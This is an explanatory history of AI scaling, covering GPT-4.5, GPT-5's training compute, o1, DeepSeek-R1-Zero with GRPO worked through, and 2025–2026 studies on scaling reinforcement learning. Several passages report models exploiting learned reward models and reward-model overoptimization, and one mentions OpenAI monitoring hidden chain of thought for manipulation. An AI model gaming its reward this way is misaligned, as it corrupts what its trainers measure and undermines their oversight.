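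Whether GPT-4.5 beat the trend or fell below it depends on how the trend is estimated. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the post extended that line to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 was on it or slightly above it. This is better evidence than a comparison of two famous models, because Meta trained the Llama models with similar methods and released them within eight months. But OpenAI improved its data and methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so some of the gain probably came from those improvements instead of compute.

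A model can be on the trend and still fail commercially. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this would have been "a big disaster" for OpenAI. That is an outsider's opinion, but it agrees with the earlier reports about Orion's weakness at coding, which Bloomberg's sources had blamed partly on a lack of coding data. In that respect, Orion was short of a particular kind of text, regardless of how much text the web held in total.

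Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a less useful test because Meta also changed the network design after Llama 3, so a disappointing result can't be blamed on size alone. The largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other labs, according to Epoch AI. Meta previewed it while it was still training and reported a score of about 74% on GPQA, close to GPT-4.5's.

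Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as a sign that scaling size and data alone was near its limits. He noted that neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, whereas OpenAI's o3 had, and used ten times the training compute of o1. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that additional money was better spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. It provides little evidence about whether making pretrained models bigger would stop improving them, particularly since nobody had yet publicly applied the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5.

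### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

In February 2025 the critic Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that the best evidence for a wall was that OpenAI had not released GPT-5, despite having every reason to. He was probably right that an attempt had fallen short, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI concluded that its final training run had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than the one before.

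According to Epoch AI, labs typically spent 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training until about September 2024. The methods behind reasoning models then made it useful to scale up post-training, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let labs cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training.

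The saving still doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives several practical reasons:

- **Experiments.** Post-training at a new scale takes many trial runs, and these cost more on a larger model.
- **Training material.** Good post-training data takes time to design and collect.
- **Competition.** Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and a larger pretraining run would have taken months.
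- **Running costs.** A smaller model is cheaper to serve, though OpenAI could also have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

These reasons concern time, chips and post-training data. Epoch AI mentions a shortage of pretraining text only as a possible limit on later models. Transformer calculated that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining, and under the Chinchilla rule that much compute requires about 58 trillion tokens. That is more than the good text in Common Crawl but near the bottom of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens estimated for the indexed web. Finding enough text would have been hard but probably possible, which may be why the shortage was not yet decisive.

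These are outside inferences, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI is confident about the direction but much less confident about the amounts. Its estimate of a tenfold saving rests on limited data, varies between benchmarks, and covers only the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of its 2024 compute. GPT-5's final run could therefore have been smaller even as OpenAI's total research effort grew.

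Chips also limited model size directly. According to Lockwood, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Hu and Tong also reported hardware failures and power shortages during large training runs. Altman wrote in late 2024 that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how to divide its computing power.

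### Did scarcity cause the turn to reinforcement learning?

Orion's results can't have prompted OpenAI's work on reasoning models. OpenAI published its study of step-by-step checking in May 2023, and that November Reuters reported on Q*, which Hu and Tong identify as an earlier name for o1. According to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI finished Orion's initial training in September 2024, the month it released a preview of o1. An expected shortage of text could have influenced the work earlier, because Villalobos and colleagues published their first estimate in 2022 and Sutskever, who worked on the step-by-step study, already expected scaling to slow. But his stated concern in 2023 was time and infrastructure, and OpenAI has not said publicly that a shortage of text led it to begin this work.

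Scarcity is a better explanation for how quickly labs increased their spending afterwards. In early November 2024 Altman said that OpenAI would focus on o1 and its successors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery*, and by then he knew about Orion. Relative returns probably still mattered more than absolute limits. A lab that could get the same improvement from reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute pretraining needed had reason to choose it even if the web had been ten times larger. Labs also returned to larger pretraining runs from late 2025, which would have made little sense if the text had run out.

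The evidence best fits a narrower shortage, a lack of good examples in valuable areas such as coding. Reinforcement learning was well suited to filling it, because a model can produce new attempts at a programming problem and tests can mark them. The labs have not disclosed how they weighed data, cost and the early results from o1, so how much each mattered is a judgement. On the public record, the promise of o1 came first, the high price of the next pretraining step made it more attractive, and the shortage of text added some urgency.

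## o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero: large-scale reinforcement learning on pretrained models, 2024–2025

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, a language model that learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published o1's scores but very little about its training. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which described in January 2025 how they had trained similar models.

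### What OpenAI published and withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on exams and programming contests. The exams include AIME, a 15-question test that US students take to qualify for the national maths olympiad. The contests include some from Codeforces, which rates competitors much as chess does.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
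| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile among people) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA, hardest set, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were large on maths, programming and physics. The score on GPQA's physics questions rose from 59.5% to 92.8%. The gains were small on GPQA's biology questions (61.6% to 69.2%) and on MMLU, which tests broad subject knowledge. OpenAI reported that o1 outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA, but added that this did not mean it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

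Two charts were more important for the labs' plans than any single score. One plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute the model used for each answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplied the compute, as in the scaling laws for pretraining. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling the method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but did not say what they were.

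Some of the best results also relied on many attempts. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by sampling 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. It also trained a version of o1 further on programming. That model scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, ranking in the 49th percentile under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Randomly chosen submissions would have scored about 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

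OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, reward, problems or amount of compute it used to train o1. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the unedited text for signs of manipulation. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI rewarded only correct final answers, checked each step as Lightman and colleagues had done, or added a search like AlphaGo's.

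### How DeepSeek set up R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described two models. R1-Zero tested what reinforcement learning alone would do to a base model, and R1 was a more usable model that DeepSeek built using R1-Zero. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because the team suspected that human solutions would limit the approaches the model tried.

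The only instruction was a short template. It described a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags, and the problem filled the user's turn. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

- **Accuracy.** For a maths problem, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against a set of tests.
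- **Format.** The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

Guo and colleagues did not score the reasoning itself, and they avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had seen language models exploit such reward models in large training runs. Their published list includes about 26,000 maths problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs, which a program can't easily check.

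### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath*. For one problem, it works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes a group of G attempts. DeepSeek used 16.
2. **Grade.** A program gives each attempt a reward r.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage A, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
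4. **Update.** Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to 6.93, and the twelve negative ones add up to −6.93. If all 16 attempts also earn the format reward, every reward and the mean rise by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

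| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a new form of the sparse-reward problem that also affects tasks that are too easy. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time produces both right and wrong attempts in about 97% of groups, but one that it solves 2% of the time does so in only about 28%. Many labs therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves in 20–80% of its attempts, according to the chapter *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* in Lambert's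 online textbook, the RLHF Book.

The update then maximises this quantity, averaged over problems:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here q is the problem, o is an attempt, and ρ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, so making a correct attempt more probable no longer raises the objective once ρ passes 1 + ε. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which allows an 11-fold rise, because tighter limits cut off learning for many tokens.

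The last term penalises drift from a reference model, as in InstructGPT, with a β of only 0.001. InstructGPT's penalty tied the model to its starting point throughout training, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from its starting point over the run.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had used for Dota and InstructGPT, normally gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy. That network has to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, which is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of sampled answers, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was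 mostly that it needed less memory, computation and tuning.

GRPO alone can't explain R1-Zero's success. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm had raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH test and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. These gains were useful but far smaller than those that followed when DeepSeek applied GRPO to a model almost a hundred times larger and rewarded correct answers.

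### From 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for about 5.3 million attempts in all. The run took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000, excluding the base model's pretraining.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. On the MATH test, accuracy soon reached 90–95% on the easier problems and rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level over the run. The base model's 15.6% on the AIME was already far above the 2–3% success rate that practitioners look for, so reinforcement learning had correct attempts to strengthen from the first step.

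Answers also grew longer throughout training, up to thousands of tokens, although the reward included no bonus for length. Longer attempts give a model room to check its work, notice a mistake and try another approach. On problems from 2024 maths competitions, Guo and colleagues found that R1 solved 61.8% using 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than one R1 answer but barely improved its score, because each new answer starts from scratch and can't correct an earlier one.

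Guo and colleagues wrote that this growth in answer length came "solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That claim is too strong, because they limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, as they acknowledged elsewhere in the paper. The model did learn to write longer answers, but within limits that engineers set.

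The size of the base model also mattered. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved. These results are direct evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning had to wait for stronger base models, although the models also differed in ways other than size.

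DeepSeek also tried the two approaches that outsiders might have expected behind o1, a process reward model and a search modelled on AlphaGo's. The team could not easily define a step or label steps automatically, which made the reward model hard to train, and the language model learned to exploit it. The search struggled because there were too many possible texts to explore, and the team could not train a reliable value network to guide it. Guo and colleagues cautioned that these failures did not prove either approach impossible.

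### How R1 repaired R1-Zero's flaws

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text. It was also bad at following instructions, because the reward ignored everything except the answer and the tags. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to correct this:

1. **First fine-tuning.** The team collected correct, readable attempts by R1-Zero at thousands of problems. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
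2. **First reinforcement learning stage.** The rewards were the same as R1-Zero's, plus one for the share of words in the intended language. If 90 of 100 words in the reasoning are in that language, the extra reward is 0.9.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The resulting model wrote many attempts, and the team kept only correct, readable ones. About 600,000 of these, with 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, became training data for another fine-tuning of V3-Base.
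4. **Second reinforcement learning stage.** This added general requests, with learned reward models to score helpfulness and safety.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the learned rewards came last because the earlier stages had to make the model's reasoning robust. The table shows the model at each stage. V3 is DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, trained from the same base model with conventional methods.

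| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

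The repair worked but lowered some scores. R1 wrote far better answers to open-ended requests than R1-Zero and scored slightly higher on AIME, but its GPQA score stayed below R1-Zero's. On a Chinese maths olympiad, it scored 78.8%, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. The language reward also slightly lowered coding scores when the team tested it separately on a smaller model.

In Stage 1, fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples raised V3-Base's AIME score to 59%, from the 15.6% at which R1-Zero had started. Once reinforcement learning had found good reasoning, a model could get much of the gain by imitating it. Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which leaves open whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones.

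In the last stage, DeepSeek ran into reward-model overoptimization, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured in 2022. When DeepSeek trained longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward score kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time as DeepSeek's report, and the RLHF Book dates both to January 22, 2025. Moonshot reported 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, close to DeepSeek's result for R1-Zero. Like DeepSeek's training method, Moonshot's compared each attempt with the average reward for the same problem and used no tree search, value network or step-by-step reward models.

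Kimi k1.5 differed from DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly in its starting point. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on long worked examples before reinforcement learning, so its results could not show whether a base model would develop long reasoning without them. Moonshot also controlled the length of answers during training to reduce needless reasoning, while DeepSeek rewarded accuracy and format regardless of length. Moonshot kept its model private, so outside researchers could examine only DeepSeek's.

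Two teams using somewhat different algorithms reached similar scores within days of each other, so the result probably did not depend on one company's software or luck. The RLHF Book lists a dozen more reports by June 2025, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, a fully open replication of reinforcement learning on a base model.

The method had forerunners besides STaR. VinePPO had given a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, and Tülu 3 had done something similar while preserving the model's general abilities. The RLHF Book attributes the difference between the earlier and later methods mainly to scale, since the earlier ones either did not scale as far or produced models that improved at maths or code but got worse at other tasks.

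### Evidence that correct answers are enough of a reward

R1-Zero showed that rewarding correct final answers can get a base model to produce long, effective reasoning without first showing it examples. The best evidence is the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but received conventional post-training and solved only about half as many AIME problems. The pretraining text was the same for both, so it can't explain the gap.

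Memorised test questions are a more serious worry. The 2024 AIME took place before V3-Base's pretraining data ended in July 2024, so the model could have trained on web pages containing the solutions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in maths alone, but this can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it, close to o1's 80%, while V3 solved about 3 of the 15 problems. Memorisation might account for a few points of the 2024 score but not for most of it.

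Some also suspected that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues said they had not deliberately used OpenAI's output in pretraining, but acknowledged that some of the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, September 2025) quoted a researcher who thought it was "fairly clear" by then that pure reinforcement learning could reach very high performance.

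Smaller models did better when they learned from a larger model's outputs than when they were trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples produced with R1, a method called distillation. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Rivals could have used the same method to train on o1's raw chain of thought if OpenAI had published it.

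### The "aha moment" and reasoning text in the pretraining data

Guo and colleagues highlighted an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training. Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait", noted an aha moment and started rechecking its steps. The team tracked ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times more frequent over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. The team took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop new ways of reasoning by itself.

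Other researchers soon found the same behaviour in models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH problems with the R1 template and found that the base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication by Liu and colleagues that found self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had begun, and concludes that reflection alone can't define an aha moment.

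These findings fit how GRPO works. It can strengthen only what appears in the model's own attempts, so a model has to write "wait" at least occasionally before training can make the word common. The sharp rise could therefore have come from a habit that was already present but rare. The timing of the rise is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers.

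*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the training stages of one family of models and finds that it came from the training data. It treats another team's report of "wait a moment" emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. It also cites opposing work, including a 2026 report by Tang and colleagues that self-verification emerged under pure reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes reflection much more frequent, but the claim that reflection originated in R1-Zero is weak.

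Guo and colleagues stated that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a great deal of maths and code, and so "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. V3-Base is unlikely to have learned to reason from copies of o1's output, because its data ended two months before OpenAI announced o1 and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning.

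DeepSeek also tested whether the method works without text from reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard fine-tuned version. The gains show that the method works without such text, but they may still depend on solutions written by people or earlier language models, which maths models are deliberately trained on. DeepSeek had found that small models fail, but this one improved with only 7 billion parameters, perhaps because its specialised maths training made up for its size.

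### What R1-Zero did not show

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, but R1-Zero had far more human help. Its base model had learned from mostly human text, and DeepSeek then trained it on exam and contest problems written by people, many with human-supplied answers. Guo and colleagues described its exploration as "independent of human priors", which is true only in the sense that DeepSeek skipped the supervised fine-tuning stage. The practical gain was that R1-Zero needed no human demonstrations of long reasoning, which are expensive to write.

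R1's conversational voice was also partly a human choice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 often wrote "I" because the team had chosen examples in that style to make the model pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues warned that the style might lead users to trust the model too much, and said it reflected their design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

The experiments provide the least evidence about tasks without a checkable answer. Pure reinforcement learning made R1-Zero worse than its base model at following instructions, lowering the score from 58.6% to 46.6%. Some skills carried over, but the evidence comes from questions that still have one right answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3% and the base model 20.1%. R1 also did better than V3 on multiple-choice questions in the social sciences and humanities.

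For writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It also used little reinforcement learning for software engineering, where tests can check the result, because the tests took too long to run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, R1 improved on V3 only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues expected methods like theirs to surpass people on any task that a program can reliably check. For other tasks, they called scaling up pure reinforcement learning "an open challenge".

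## How far reinforcement learning scales, and how much rests on pretraining, 2025–2026

After R1-Zero, labs with larger budgets than DeepSeek's had to decide how much more to spend on reinforcement learning, and whether that money would be better spent on pretraining. From late 2025, researchers published measurements relevant to both decisions, but nearly all the measurements came from models far smaller than those the leading labs sell.

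### How much compute went into reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gathered three figures from the companies' own publications. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Company that stated it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute | DeepSeek |
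| o3 | More than 10 times o1's | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | A similar jump from Grok 3 | xAI |

Only DeepSeek's figure gives a share of compute, because the other two are multiples of amounts that OpenAI and xAI have not disclosed. DeepSeek's share implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. It is about twice the 1.6% that OpenAI had spent on InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, although OpenAI counted arithmetic operations instead of hours. The new method therefore first succeeded with a share of compute not much larger than RLHF's.

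In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford noted that a chart in the Grok 4 launch video seemed to show as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. This is an outsider's reading of a promotional chart, so it is much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's figure.

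He also explained that reinforcement learning could grow so fast at first because it was the smaller of the two training stages, so a tenfold increase in it hardly changed the total cost. The table shows what his reasoning implies for three successive tenfold increases.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total compute, with pretraining as 1 | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
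| From 1% to 10% | From 1.01 to 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | From 1.10 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | From 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |

### A learning curve with a ceiling

Scaling laws had let labs forecast the result of a large pretraining run before paying for it. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an equivalent in reinforcement learning. In most experiments they took a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, and trained it with variants of GRPO on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems they had held back. This formula fitted the results:

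$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R_C is the pass rate after using compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises.

When B is 1, the model has made 1/(1 + 1), or half, of its possible gain at the midpoint. At ten times that compute it has made 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, and at a hundred times it has made 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. The team's largest run had a B of about 1.7, which makes the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the end.

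| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the possible gain if B = 1 | Share of the possible gain if B = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 2% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99.96% |

Pretraining's power laws have no such plateau. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same 11%, however much compute the lab has already used. By contrast, on the curve with B = 1, going from 10 to 100 times the midpoint adds 8 percentage points of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one.

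A power law can also have a ceiling, in the form A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. At high compute the S-shaped curve approaches this formula, so the choice between them matters mainly when a lab has seen only the early part of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted both to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% when it began at 5,000. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases, and the run leveled off near 65%.

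The forecast was good, but it covered only a doubling, from 50,000 hours to 100,000. With a larger Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, the team predicted the result at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. OpenAI had tested the pretraining laws over a hundredfold increase in compute with GPT-3. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training problems, so the 65% ceiling applies only to one small model trained on one set of maths questions.

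Even with the same model and problems, the ceiling depended on engineering. In a typical run, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. The two groups ran different software and calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's updates depend on the ratio between these probabilities, and when the team calculated the network's last layer more precisely, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. The original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Some methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a lab that compared methods only in short runs could easily choose the wrong one.

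Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, preferred a power law for the error rate. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The power law fitted almost perfectly, and a fit to the smaller models predicted how fast the largest would learn. Taken literally, the formula implies that errors shrink towards zero. The Meta study's failed power-law forecast is a reason to doubt this, since a formula can closely match the rising part of a curve and still be wrong about where it ends.

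Both studies found that larger pretrained models gained more from reinforcement learning. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the advantage of size grew more slowly above 32 billion parameters, and the 32-billion model initially led the 72-billion one because the same compute allowed it more training steps. Tan and colleagues also found that a lab short of problems could reuse each one up to 25 times without clear harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

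### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Neither study varied how long a model had been pretrained. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did so with chess, where models are small enough to train many times and a program can check every move. Their training copied the stages used for language models:

1. **Pretraining.** Models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each move took four tokens.
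2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one. This reasoning consisted only of chess moves, with no words.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practised on puzzles with GRPO. They earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 after any mistake.

The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used four of the model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and pretrained each for 8 to 11 different lengths. A model's pretraining loss predicted how many puzzles it would solve after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at the smallest reinforcement learning budget and 0.99 at the largest. A value of 1 would mean that sorting the models by pretraining loss gives their final order.

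Shen and colleagues summarised the results in a formula:

$$R = f(L) + g\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, and f(L), which depends on the pretraining loss L, is that share at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute C. It grew mainly with the amount of pretraining text and slightly with model size.

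Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-pretrained model solves 50% of puzzles at a reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, while a weaker one solves 40% and gains 6. With a tenth of the reference amount, they solve 40% and 34%. With ten times the reference amount, they solve 60% and 46%. The weaker model therefore falls further behind as both get more reinforcement learning, from 6 points to 14.

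The straight-line formula can hold only over a limited range, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues derived it from the S-shaped curve as an approximation for runs that had not yet levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling, which was also higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

The researchers then asked how to split a fixed compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little compute, the gain from starting reinforcement learning early was smaller than the loss from starting with a weaker model. With more compute, additional pretraining brought diminishing improvements. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to find the best recipe at each budget, the share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter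 model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

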